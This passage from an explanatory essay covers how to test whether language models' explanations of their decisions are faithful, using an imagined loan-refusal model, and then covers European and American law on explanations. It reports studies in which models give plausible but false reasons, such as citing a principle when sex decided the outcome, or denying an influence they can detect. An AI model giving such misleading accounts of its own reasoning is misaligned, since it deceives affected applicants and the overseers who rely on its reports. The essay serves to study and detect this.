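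The explanation is also incomplete because it omits the hour she applied, which matters almost as much. The two smallest changes may be due to chance, which can easily produce differences of up to 6 points with 200 runs. The missing comma serves as a control. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's output, so a bank that never tries a meaningless edit can't tell how much of an effect comes from the applicant detail it changed.

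If lowering her credit use had made no difference, the stated reason would look false, unless her credit use and her late payments were each enough for a refusal. In that case, the late payments alone would still lead to a refusal. To test for this, the bank would have to change both at once.

A false explanation can pass the test if the edit changes more than the tester intended. The bank might bring her credit use down to 30 percent by lowering the balance in her file. If the model's decision depended on the amount she owes and not on her limit, the refusal rate would still fall. Raising her limit instead would lower her credit use without changing the amount she owes.

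Pepa Atanasova and colleagues published a version of this test in 2023. They inserted words into a text and checked whether explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted before "stays late", the model might answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

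The 2023 test looked only at edits that changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by mentioning everything. Noah Siegel and colleagues closed this loophole by also counting edits that had no effect. For yes-or-no data, the score is the correlation between influence and mention:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a counts the edits that changed the answer and appear in the explanation, b those that changed it but don't appear, c those that appear but didn't change it, and d those that did neither. Suppose the bank makes 400 edits to many files and gets a = 60, b = 40, c = 60 and d = 240. Of the edits that changed the answer, 60 percent appear in the explanations, but φ is only about 0.38 because 60 edits that didn't change it appear too. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, two small open models scored close to zero before any special training.

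In 2025, Katie Matton and colleagues extended the method from single words to whole concepts, such as a patient's age. This is closer to what an applicant wants to know, but realistic edits are hard to make. Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), and some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. They also object that changing one concept at a time misses combinations, such as high credit use that counts against an applicant only if she has recently paid late.

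### Predicting decisions on similar files

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar applicants, a property called simulatability. Suppose the bank selects 100 real files that each differ from the applicant's in one or two facts, and a second language model predicts the first model's decision on each. The second model gets 70 right when it has seen only her file and the refusal, and 79 when it has also read the explanation.

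Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the loan model, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. An explanation that allowed perfect predictions would score 100 percent, a useless one 0, and a misleading one below 0.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real records about matters such as heart disease, income and bank marketing, and the rest were moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. Five models made the predictions, four of them among the 18. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7 percent and Claude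 Opus 4.5 scored 28.4 percent.

Despite these averages, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of steering it into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men. Across all the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalised gain of −30.4 percent, so observers would have done better without them.

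Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers on different runs. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 77.8 percent. The gain from the model's explanations was 35.6 percent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100 percent.

A positive gain shows that the explanation contains useful information about the model's behaviour, but that information needn't come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for Gemma 3. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, which is evidence of some privileged access, but the unrelated models'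 explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

This also suggests how a false explanation could pass. If the loan model usually penalises high credit use, a sentence about credit use will help predict many of its decisions, even if the hour made the difference in this one. Some of the gain may also have little to do with reasons. Without explanations, the predictors wrongly expected a small change in the facts to change the answer in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations reduced that to between 12 and 20 percent. An explanation that simply made the refusal sound firm might have a similar effect.

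The score also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, because they were already better without explanations. So a low gain may mean that the predictor could already guess the reason from the file.

The test is also poor at detecting rare influences. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations in their experiments were unfaithful mainly because it is hard to describe how a model uses relevant facts, not because of an attempt to hide social bias. That seems reasonable for their data, but if race changes 3 percent of a model's decisions, as in some of the hiring experiments, omitting it from the explanations will hardly affect the average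 accuracy of predictions.

### Changing the chain of thought

If the loan model writes a chain of thought before it decides, the bank can change that text too. Suppose the model writes four sentences:

1. She has a steady job.
2. She uses 80 percent of her limit.
3. People who use most of their credit often fall behind on payments.
4. The bank should therefore refuse the loan.

With this text in place, the probability of a refusal is 90 percent. The bank then tries four changes that Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023.

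| Change to the chain of thought (invented figures) | Probability of refusal | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cut off after the first sentence** | 84% | 6 points |
| **Replaced entirely with dots** | 80% | 10 points |
| **"80 percent" changed to "8 percent", and the rest written anew** | 35% | 55 points |
| **First half reworded, and the rest written anew** | 88% | 2 points |

Lanham and colleagues recorded whether the answer changed. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, the drop in the model's score for its original answer. For the first three changes, a large drop counts as a sign of faithfulness. Rewording keeps the meaning, so it should cause almost no drop.

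The loan model does well when the bank inserts an error into its written reasoning or rewords it, but poorly when the bank cuts the reasoning off or replaces it with dots. These results are compatible because the model still has the file and can work out a refusal without the written reasoning, but follows that reasoning when it contradicts the file. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives both effects as reasons to distrust such tests, because a model can reconstruct what the experimenter deleted, and an inserted error may override the reasoning the model would otherwise have used.

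Passing the test therefore shows that the text affects the answer, but not that the reasons it gives are the real ones. Even if the hour of her application led the model to write about her credit use, changing the sentence about credit use could still change the decision. If the model fails, it can reach the same answer without the text, but her credit use may still be the real reason, because the model can take it into account without writing it down.

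Tutek and colleagues tested the inserted errors on four small models and four sets of questions. The share of answers that changed ranged from 16 to 65 percent and varied widely even for the same model. Llama-3-8B, for example, changed its answer on 16 percent of questions in a science set and 32 percent in a general knowledge set that requires several steps. These percentages cover only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

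### Removing a step from the weights

To stop the model from reconstructing a deleted step, Tutek and colleagues try to remove the step's content from the model's weights. This is a form of unlearning, which means adjusting a trained model so that it loses particular information. For the loan model, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Ask for a decision with a chain of thought and again without one. Continue only if the two decisions agree, because otherwise the model may have reasoned differently.
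2. Choose one sentence, such as the third, about people who use most of their credit.
3. Adjust some of the weights over five rounds to make the sentence's content words less likely, while keeping the model's other output as stable as possible.
4. Ask the adjusted model for a decision without a chain of thought.
5. Restore the original weights and repeat the procedure for each of the other sentences.

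Tutek and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if removing any one step changes the answer. They also give each step a score:

score of step i = p(original answer, original model) − p(original answer, model without step i)

Suppose removing the third sentence lowers the probability of refusal from 90 to 45 percent. The score is 0.45, and approval becomes the more likely decision. The bank also needs to check that the adjustment removed the sentence and little else. If the sentence's probability fell from 0.20 to 0.10, the removal was 50 percent effective. If decisions on 19 of 20 other files stayed the same, it was 95 percent specific. Without the specificity check, a model could pass even if it had lost all ability to assess loans.

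In the published experiments, removal was on average 19 to 72 percent effective, depending on the model and the questions. Between 95 and 99.5 percent of the answers to other questions stayed the same, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By this measure, 22 to 71 percent of the chains of thought were faithful. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this share was higher than the share measured with inserted errors.

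A pass is good evidence that the model's answer depended on knowledge it had expressed in the chain of thought. It is stronger evidence than an answer that changes after an edit to the text, because the adjusted model has no text to copy from when it answers. Tutek and colleagues also had another model compare the chains of thought written before and after the removal. In 67 to 94 percent of the cases they examined, the new chain of thought supported a different answer.

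But side effects can also produce a pass. The chains of thought had about five steps on average. If each removal changed 3 percent of unrelated answers, and these changes were independent, about 14 percent of chains would pass by accident (1 − 0.97⁵). That may be an overestimate, since some of the other questions depend on the same knowledge and their answers should change. A chain could also pass because of its last sentence alone. In one published example, removing a step that merely stated the answer made that answer less likely.

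Tutek and colleagues give three possible explanations for a failed test: the removal didn't work, the model had another route to the same answer, or the chain of thought was unfaithful. They therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on faithfulness. The lowest figure, 22 percent, comes from the combination where removal was least effective, and across all combinations the correlation between effectiveness and measured faithfulness was 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains of thought are generally faithful and that better removal would show it. But a stronger adjustment might change more answers simply because it does more damage to the model.

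The test is also poorly suited to the loan case. The bank can make the model forget that high credit use is a sign of risk, but the applicant's figure of 80 percent is in the file, not in the weights. Sun and colleagues add that numbers are hard to unlearn because the model needs the same symbols for unrelated calculations.

Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer. The correlation between these ratings and the steps' scores was only 0.15. If a bank had people read the reasoning and pick out the decisive sentence, they would often pick the wrong one.

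### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can show that its explanations fit its answers, but not that the explanations describe the computation that produced those answers.

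Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which they present as a test of self-consistency. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, and separately how much it contributed to the explanation. The score is the similarity of the two lists:

similarity = Σ aᵢeᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ eᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the contribution of part i to the answer and eᵢ is its contribution to the explanation. Suppose the hour, credit use and late payments contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the refusal, but 0, 0.9 and 0.1 to the explanation. The similarity is about 0.46, out of a maximum of 1. In one of Parcalabescu and Frank's comparisons, the average similarity for chains of thought ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the inputs' contributions to the explanation bore little resemblance to their contributions to the answer.

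Their criticism is strongest for tests that edit the chain of thought, which only show that the answer follows from the text. It matters less when the bank edits the file. The applicant wants to know whether her credit use made a difference, and 70 fewer refusals in 200 runs show that it did, whatever computation lies behind them. Explaining how the model turned her credit use into a refusal requires evidence from inside the model, as in the addition study. Unlearning comes closer because it changes the weights, but it still measures the effect through the model's answers.

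Faithfulness tests can disagree, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) applied two metrics to the same explanations, and the results disagreed about half the time. One metric averages three scores, one of which measures whether questions about the explanation can be answered from it. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and counts the original as faithful if the model then switches to that answer. A model that accepts whatever it reads would score very well on the second metric.

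The figure of one half is hard to interpret, though. The researchers labelled only the top quarter of explanations on the first metric as faithful. If three quarters count as faithful on the second metric, the labels must differ for at least half of the explanations, even if both metrics rank them in the same order. If half count as faithful on the second metric, the labels would also differ about half the time for two unrelated metrics. The result shows that the choice of metric and cut-off matters, but not how different the underlying qualities are.

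Sun and colleagues have better evidence that the metrics measure different things. They trained three small models to do well on one metric and checked whether their scores on the others improved. When they trained on one way of editing the chain of thought, scores for the other three improved in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Training models to respond to inserted errors made them less stable under rewording in 8 of 12 cases. Studies that use different metrics have also reached opposite conclusions about model size. According to Mayne and colleagues, Siegel's group found larger models more faithful, Matton's group found them less faithful, and Parcalabescu and Frank had mixed results.

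No independent standard can settle these disagreements, because nobody has a complete and readable account of why an ordinary language model gave an answer. Researchers can build partial standards. Zaman and Srivastava edited models to create pairs of explanations, one of which should be more faithful, then checked whether the metrics ranked them correctly. The experiment with Macbeth's randomly chosen preferences for flats also provided known weights for comparison. A metric that fails in such a controlled case is faulty, but one that passes may still fail on an ordinary loan file, where researchers haven't set the reason in advance.

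### Training for faithful explanations

A metric can also serve as a training target. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka blanked out each word of a sentence in turn to find the one that most affected a model's answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then trained the model to name the word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would change the answer. They counted an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the answer.

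The researchers trained two models on three tasks and three styles of explanation. Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations. When the larger model judged whether a message was positive or negative, its share of faithful answers to "which word mattered most?" rose from 14 to 26 percent, and its share of successful replacements from 30 to 60 percent. Training on correct answers didn't have this effect, so the improvement came from the explanations.

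All the other scores after training were below 50 percent. This may be partly because many answers don't depend on any single word. Even the explanations the researchers had constructed for training on these messages passed only 30 to 44 percent of the time. A model that correctly names the most important word will fail this test if the other words are enough to support its answer.

Models trained on one style of explanation also improved on the others, and Doi and colleagues report signs of improvement on unfamiliar tasks for one style. Training models to name a single word mostly helped even when they could name several, though the smaller model's replacements became slightly less faithful.

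Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train free-form explanations. The model got a reward of 1 if it mentioned an edit that had changed its answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The edits were either randomly inserted words or a person's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For inserted words, the correlation between an edit's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For opinions, the correlation was 0.66 and 0.61, respectively.

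The researchers also trained models only to predict whether an edit had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but they still didn't mention the edit in their explanations and often wrote that the inserted word hadn't affected their decision. So a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. The paper reports the same two scores for opinions under both kinds of training, which is surprising and may be a copying error. The figures for inserted words are therefore safer to compare.

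The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of edit. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer in either direction. Explanations also became shorter, particularly when the model mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations reduce false mentions but may leave out context readers need.

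Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which edits were influential. They never updated these labels, which they acknowledge is another problem with the scores. Training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations, so part of the measured improvement may come from decisions moving towards the old labels.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, training on the unlearning test carried over more reliably, improving scores on the other metrics in 47 of 55 comparisons, although the gains were generally small. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and models with at most 8 billion weights. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on the tests that edit the chain of thought to better agreement between the reasoning and the final answer. Better agreement would make the loan model's explanation more coherent, but the explanation might still leave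 out the hour she applied.

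## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what European law requires of an explanation

A bank has little reason to test whether its explanations are faithful unless the law requires true ones. The leading European Union case on this question involves a woman known in the court papers as CK. A mobile operator in Austria refused her a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

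CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

### What the company told her

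The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the information. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had told her the score and that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had breached the GDPR.

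That ruling became final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused her request on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough. The company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She then took the matter to Vienna's administrative court.

The Vienna court suspected that the explanation she had received was false. The information the company had sent her, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right to receive information would be "meaningless and useless" if companies could give incorrect information without anyone being able to check it.

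The court appointed an expert, who said that the company had to disclose at least

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value she had received for each factor, and
- the bands within which different data receive the same value.

With these, CK could recalculate her score, much as a credit applicant can add up her points on a scorecard. But she couldn't be sure that the company had used this formula for her, so the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

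Such a list could expose a false explanation. Suppose the company claims that a score is the average of four ratings, each from 0 to 100. Two people on the list have the same ratings except for their address, where one is 40 points higher. Their scores should differ by 40/4, or 10 points. If they differ by 28, the weight of the address is 28/40, or 0.7, and the company's claim is false. Glenn Rodríguez used similar reasoning about his COMPAS score, but he had to find the other prisoners himself.

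The list would contain other people's data, and the formula might be a trade secret. In 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this information CK could demand.

### "Actually applied"

Dun & Bradstreet could owe CK an explanation even though it was the phone company that refused her. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's observation that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is insufficient.

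On 27 February 2025, the Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to obtain the result from her personal data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

The Court started from the wording of the GDPR, which differs between languages. For example, the Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, and the Romanian version refers to relevant information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) allows people to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court found a genuine right to an explanation, as Richard de la Tour (2024) had advised in *Opinion of Advocate General*. Earlier readers of the GDPR had disputed that this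 right existed.

The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet this duty with a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. A faithful trace is therefore not always a legally adequate explanation. The scorecard's 25 + 35 + 10 + 30 = 100 might be adequate if the bank says what each number stands for, but a log of the billions of multiplications in a language model would not. The Court added that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty, so a bank can't excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its model.

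The word "actually" matters most for language models. A clear account of a sensible way to assess borrowers doesn't meet the requirement if the bank assessed this borrower differently. An explanation can also be intelligible without being plausible, so an odd reason, such as the hour at which someone applied, could still meet the requirement.

The Court also addressed the suspicion that the explanation given to CK was false. If Dun & Bradstreet had never shown her the profile the phone company relied on, she could demand it under her general right to see data about herself. If that profile differed from the result of the supposed equal weighting, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure that actually produced it.

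The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the person receiving it can determine that it is accurate. The CJEU replied that the applicant has a right to check her personal data, but it did not endorse a general right to check the explanation. The ruling does not automatically entitle her to the list of other people's scores. The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide the dispute.

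### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information when access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this conflicts with the GDPR, because the right of access must be weighed against trade secrecy case by case, and a country can't fix the result in advance. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

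CK is in a considerably better position than Eric Loomis, whose request to examine COMPAS failed in Wisconsin on trade secret grounds. Even if an authority withholds the formula from CK, it can compare the formula with what the company told her.

But the procedure starts only when a company says it is withholding something. If a bank sends a refused applicant a fluent but false explanation and claims no secrets, this rule doesn't require it to hand anything over. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can still demand any information it needs for its work, though someone must first give it a reason to investigate.

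Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association to draw its attention to the ruling.

### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

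This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which describes what change in the input would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without requiring companies to disclose how their models work.

Their method searches for an altered file x′ that gives the desired output and differs as little as possible from the real file x. It minimises

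λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two files. The number λ is the weight given to reaching the desired output, and the search increases it until the output is close enough. One way to measure distance is to divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then add up the results.

The refused applicant in the scorecard example has 100 points and needs 120. Her credit use of 80 percent earns 10 points, while 70 percent would earn 30. If credit use typically varies by 20 percentage points, the distance to a file with 70 percent is 10/20, or 0.5. That file scores exactly 120, so its loss is just the distance, 0.5. Her unchanged file has a loss of λ × (100 − 120)², or 400λ, so the altered file has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.00125.

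Other changes would also get her the loan:

| Change to her file | New total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Credit use of 70 percent instead of 80** | 25 + 35 + 30 + 30 = 120 | Approved |
| **As many points for late payments as the average of those who just passed** | 25 + 55 + 10 + 30 = 120 | Approved |
| **Maximum points for time in job** | 40 + 35 + 10 + 30 = 115 | Refused |
| **Maximum points for both time in job and length of credit history** | 40 + 35 + 10 + 45 = 130 | Approved |

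The bank could therefore write: "If you had been using 70 percent of your credit limit or less, we would have approved the loan." This one sentence is true, reveals hardly anything about the scorecard and gives her something to act on.

But the bank could write an equally true letter from each approval in the table, and it chooses which one to send. If the letter mentions only credit use, the applicant won't learn that her late payments put her furthest behind the people who just passed. Wachter and her co-authors suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, which would reduce this problem.

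A language model makes even a simple counterfactual harder to state truthfully. When the applicant's credit use was lowered to 30 percent, the imaginary bank's model still refused her in 55 percent of runs, so telling her that lower credit use would have got her the loan would be misleading. The bank could instead report the refusal rates before and after the change. It would have to run the altered file through the model to get them, because asking the model what would have changed its decision only produces another self-explanation.

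### Whether the decision was wrong

A counterfactual can be accurate about a bad rule. The woman in the Robodebt example earned A$26,000 in half a year and then correctly claimed benefits. The system could have given her this explanation: "If you had earned A$2,600 or less over the whole year, you would have no debt." Under the simplified rules, that is correct, because an average of A$100 a fortnight wouldn't have reduced her benefit. But it implies that the problem is how much she earned, when the fault is that the department averaged her earnings.

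The same goes for a discriminatory lender. Suppose a bank requires 120 points from most people but 130 from those born abroad. It could truthfully tell an immigrant with 125 points that she would have got the loan if she had used less of her available credit. It could just as truthfully tell her that she would have got it if she had been born in the country, and she would need that second explanation to contest the decision.

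To contest a decision, people need to know which facts about them the company used and why it treats those facts as it does. In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for this purpose. Before drawing high-risk conclusions about people, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for those conclusions and show whether its method is statistically reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable conclusions. For the scorecard, the bank might have to show how often borrowers in each band of credit use had failed to repay. CK's expert asked instead for evidence that would have shown whether the company applied the formula it disclosed.

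The law could also let her, or an expert acting for her, submit altered files and see the results. For a language model, this would be the most useful option, since it could reveal an influence missing from the model's explanation, such as the hour she applied. Bordt and colleagues similarly recommend that examiners test systems directly. However, someone with unlimited tests could reconstruct a simple scorecard and sell it or show others how to game it. To prevent this, an authority could run the tests on her behalf and give her only the findings, much as the CJEU's procedure handles trade secrets.

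Unlike a list of desirable changes to her file, either right could give her grounds for an objection that the bank would have to answer.

### Three rights to an explanation

Two European laws newer than the GDPR also entitle people to explanations. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers consumer loans and applies from 20 November 2026 through national laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

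| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Trigger** | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
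| **Content** | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |
| **Who must explain** | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |

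The main difference is how much a person may be involved before the right disappears. If a loan officer genuinely weighs a language model's recommendation and decides for herself, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant may have no right under Article 15(1)(h). The applicant would still have one under the directive, which only requires that the assessment involve automated processing. The directive also entitles the applicant to give their view and have a person at the bank review the decision. The directive probably wouldn't have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract with monthly payments is generally not a credit agreement.

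Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It is therefore likely to be more useful in recruitment than in lending, for example when a model ranks CVs and a manager picks from the top of the list.

It is unclear from the text whether Article 86 already applies. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that the new date of 2 December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Article 86 is outside those sections, in Chapter IX. Another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* against assuming that the postponement covers everything.

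That supports the view that applicants can already use Article 86. But the right applies only to a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank could therefore argue that its system won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. The first reading fits the list of postponed sections better, but the second is plausible, and a company planning for either should assume that an applicant may ask for an explanation.

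The postponement matters even on the first reading, because it covers Sections 2 and 3, which contain the duties to build high-risk systems that record events automatically and to keep the resulting logs. An applicant might therefore have a right to an explanation for more than a year before the AI Act requires anyone to keep the logs that could help verify it.

### A fluent but false reason

Suppose the bank lets its language model decide alone and copies the model's own explanation into the letter. The reason given for the refusal is the applicant's short time in her job, but tests would show that the decision depended on the hour she applied.

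This would breach Article 15(1)(h) as the CJEU reads it, because the letter doesn't describe the procedure and principles actually applied. It shouldn't matter that the bank believed the model, since the duty concerns what the explanation contains. A true but incomplete letter could also breach it. If both credit use and the hour affected the result and the bank mentions only credit use, she can't tell which of her data the bank used. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that she must be able to understand how the bank used her data, although press releases aren't binding.

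A bank that takes this requirement seriously can't rely on the reason for refusal in the model's output. It could rerun the applicant's file with different facts and tell her how the refusal rate changes, which seems to fit the CJEU's remark about varying the data. That explanation would still be partial, and it isn't clear how complete a court would require it to be.

The Consumer Credit Directive doesn't contain the words "actually applied", but a court would probably read it in the same way as the GDPR, because a false account of a credit assessment is hardly an explanation of it. The applicant can also have a person review the decision, which might correct the result without revealing the model's reasons. If the reviewer examines the file afresh and refuses the loan because of her late payments, that may be the true reason for the second decision, but she still doesn't know why the model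 refused her.

Article 86 leaves the most room for a false reason. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because of the hour at which the applicant applied, but its explanation cites her short time in her job. A loan officer finds the explanation convincing and refuses the loan for that reason. If the bank reports that a model recommended refusal and that the officer acted on the applicant's short time in her job, it has accurately described the system's role and the main elements of the officer's decision, but nobody at the bank knows why the model recommended refusal. Article 86 doesn't say explicitly whether "the main elements of the decision" include the model's own grounds.

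The applicant would be unlikely to discover the problem herself in any of these cases. The explanation CK received aroused suspicion because it said her credit was very good, although she had been refused a €10 phone contract. A language model asked to explain a refusal produces reasons for refusing, so its explanation normally wouldn't contain such a contradiction. If the applicant requested her data, she could learn that the bank had recorded the hour, but not that the hour had counted against her.

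A data protection authority could check whether the explanation in the bank's letter is true if it had access to the exact version of the model, the bank's instructions to it, the settings and the applicant's file. It would have to run each version of the file many times. A court could appoint an expert to do the same, as the Vienna court did for a simpler kind of score. The bank's own staff could do it most easily, before sending the letter, but they have the least to gain from discovering that the explanation is false.

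### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest recent penalty for automated decisions. According to the summary of the findings in Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026), Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, and automatically deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings.

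The CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's decisions counted as automated because no person took part in them, and that they significantly affected drivers, who could no longer earn money through the platform. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had given drivers too little information about them. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the legal basis as Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts such decisions, and Article 13, which requires companies to inform people when collecting their data.

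Uber disputes part of the factual basis. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report carried in Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) adds that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute decisions. Uber has appealed. The authority says Uber has since changed its practices.

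The authority didn't need to decide whether Uber had given any driver a false reason. Records and witnesses can usually show whether a person took part in a decision and whether the company told drivers about the software. A false self-explanation is harder to prove because the letter exists, reads well and may even have an employee's signature on it.

The fine also came late, about six years after the complaint and four years after the conduct ended. In 2020, a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to the French authority, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The drivers at least knew they had lost their accounts and could compare their experiences. Refused borrowers rarely know each other, and each would have a letter with a reason that seemed to fit her own file.

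Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said that a person should have looked at Uber's decisions first. Human review helps only if the reviewer can see more than the model's fluent explanation and has the power to disagree. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a March 2025 draft in which the authority argued that human assessors need real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. In April 2026, the authority opened a consultation on a second draft, about the right to an explanation, which covers how specific an explanation must be and how far trade secrets can limit it.

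Article 22, the rule behind the fine, may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed turning it from an individual right into a set of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. PPC Land reports that this would let a company leave a decision entirely to software even if a person could have made it.

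## American credit refusals: the duty to give the reasons actually used

In CK's case, Europe's highest court ruled that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied. American lenders have had a narrower but more specific duty for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons in an adverse-action notice.

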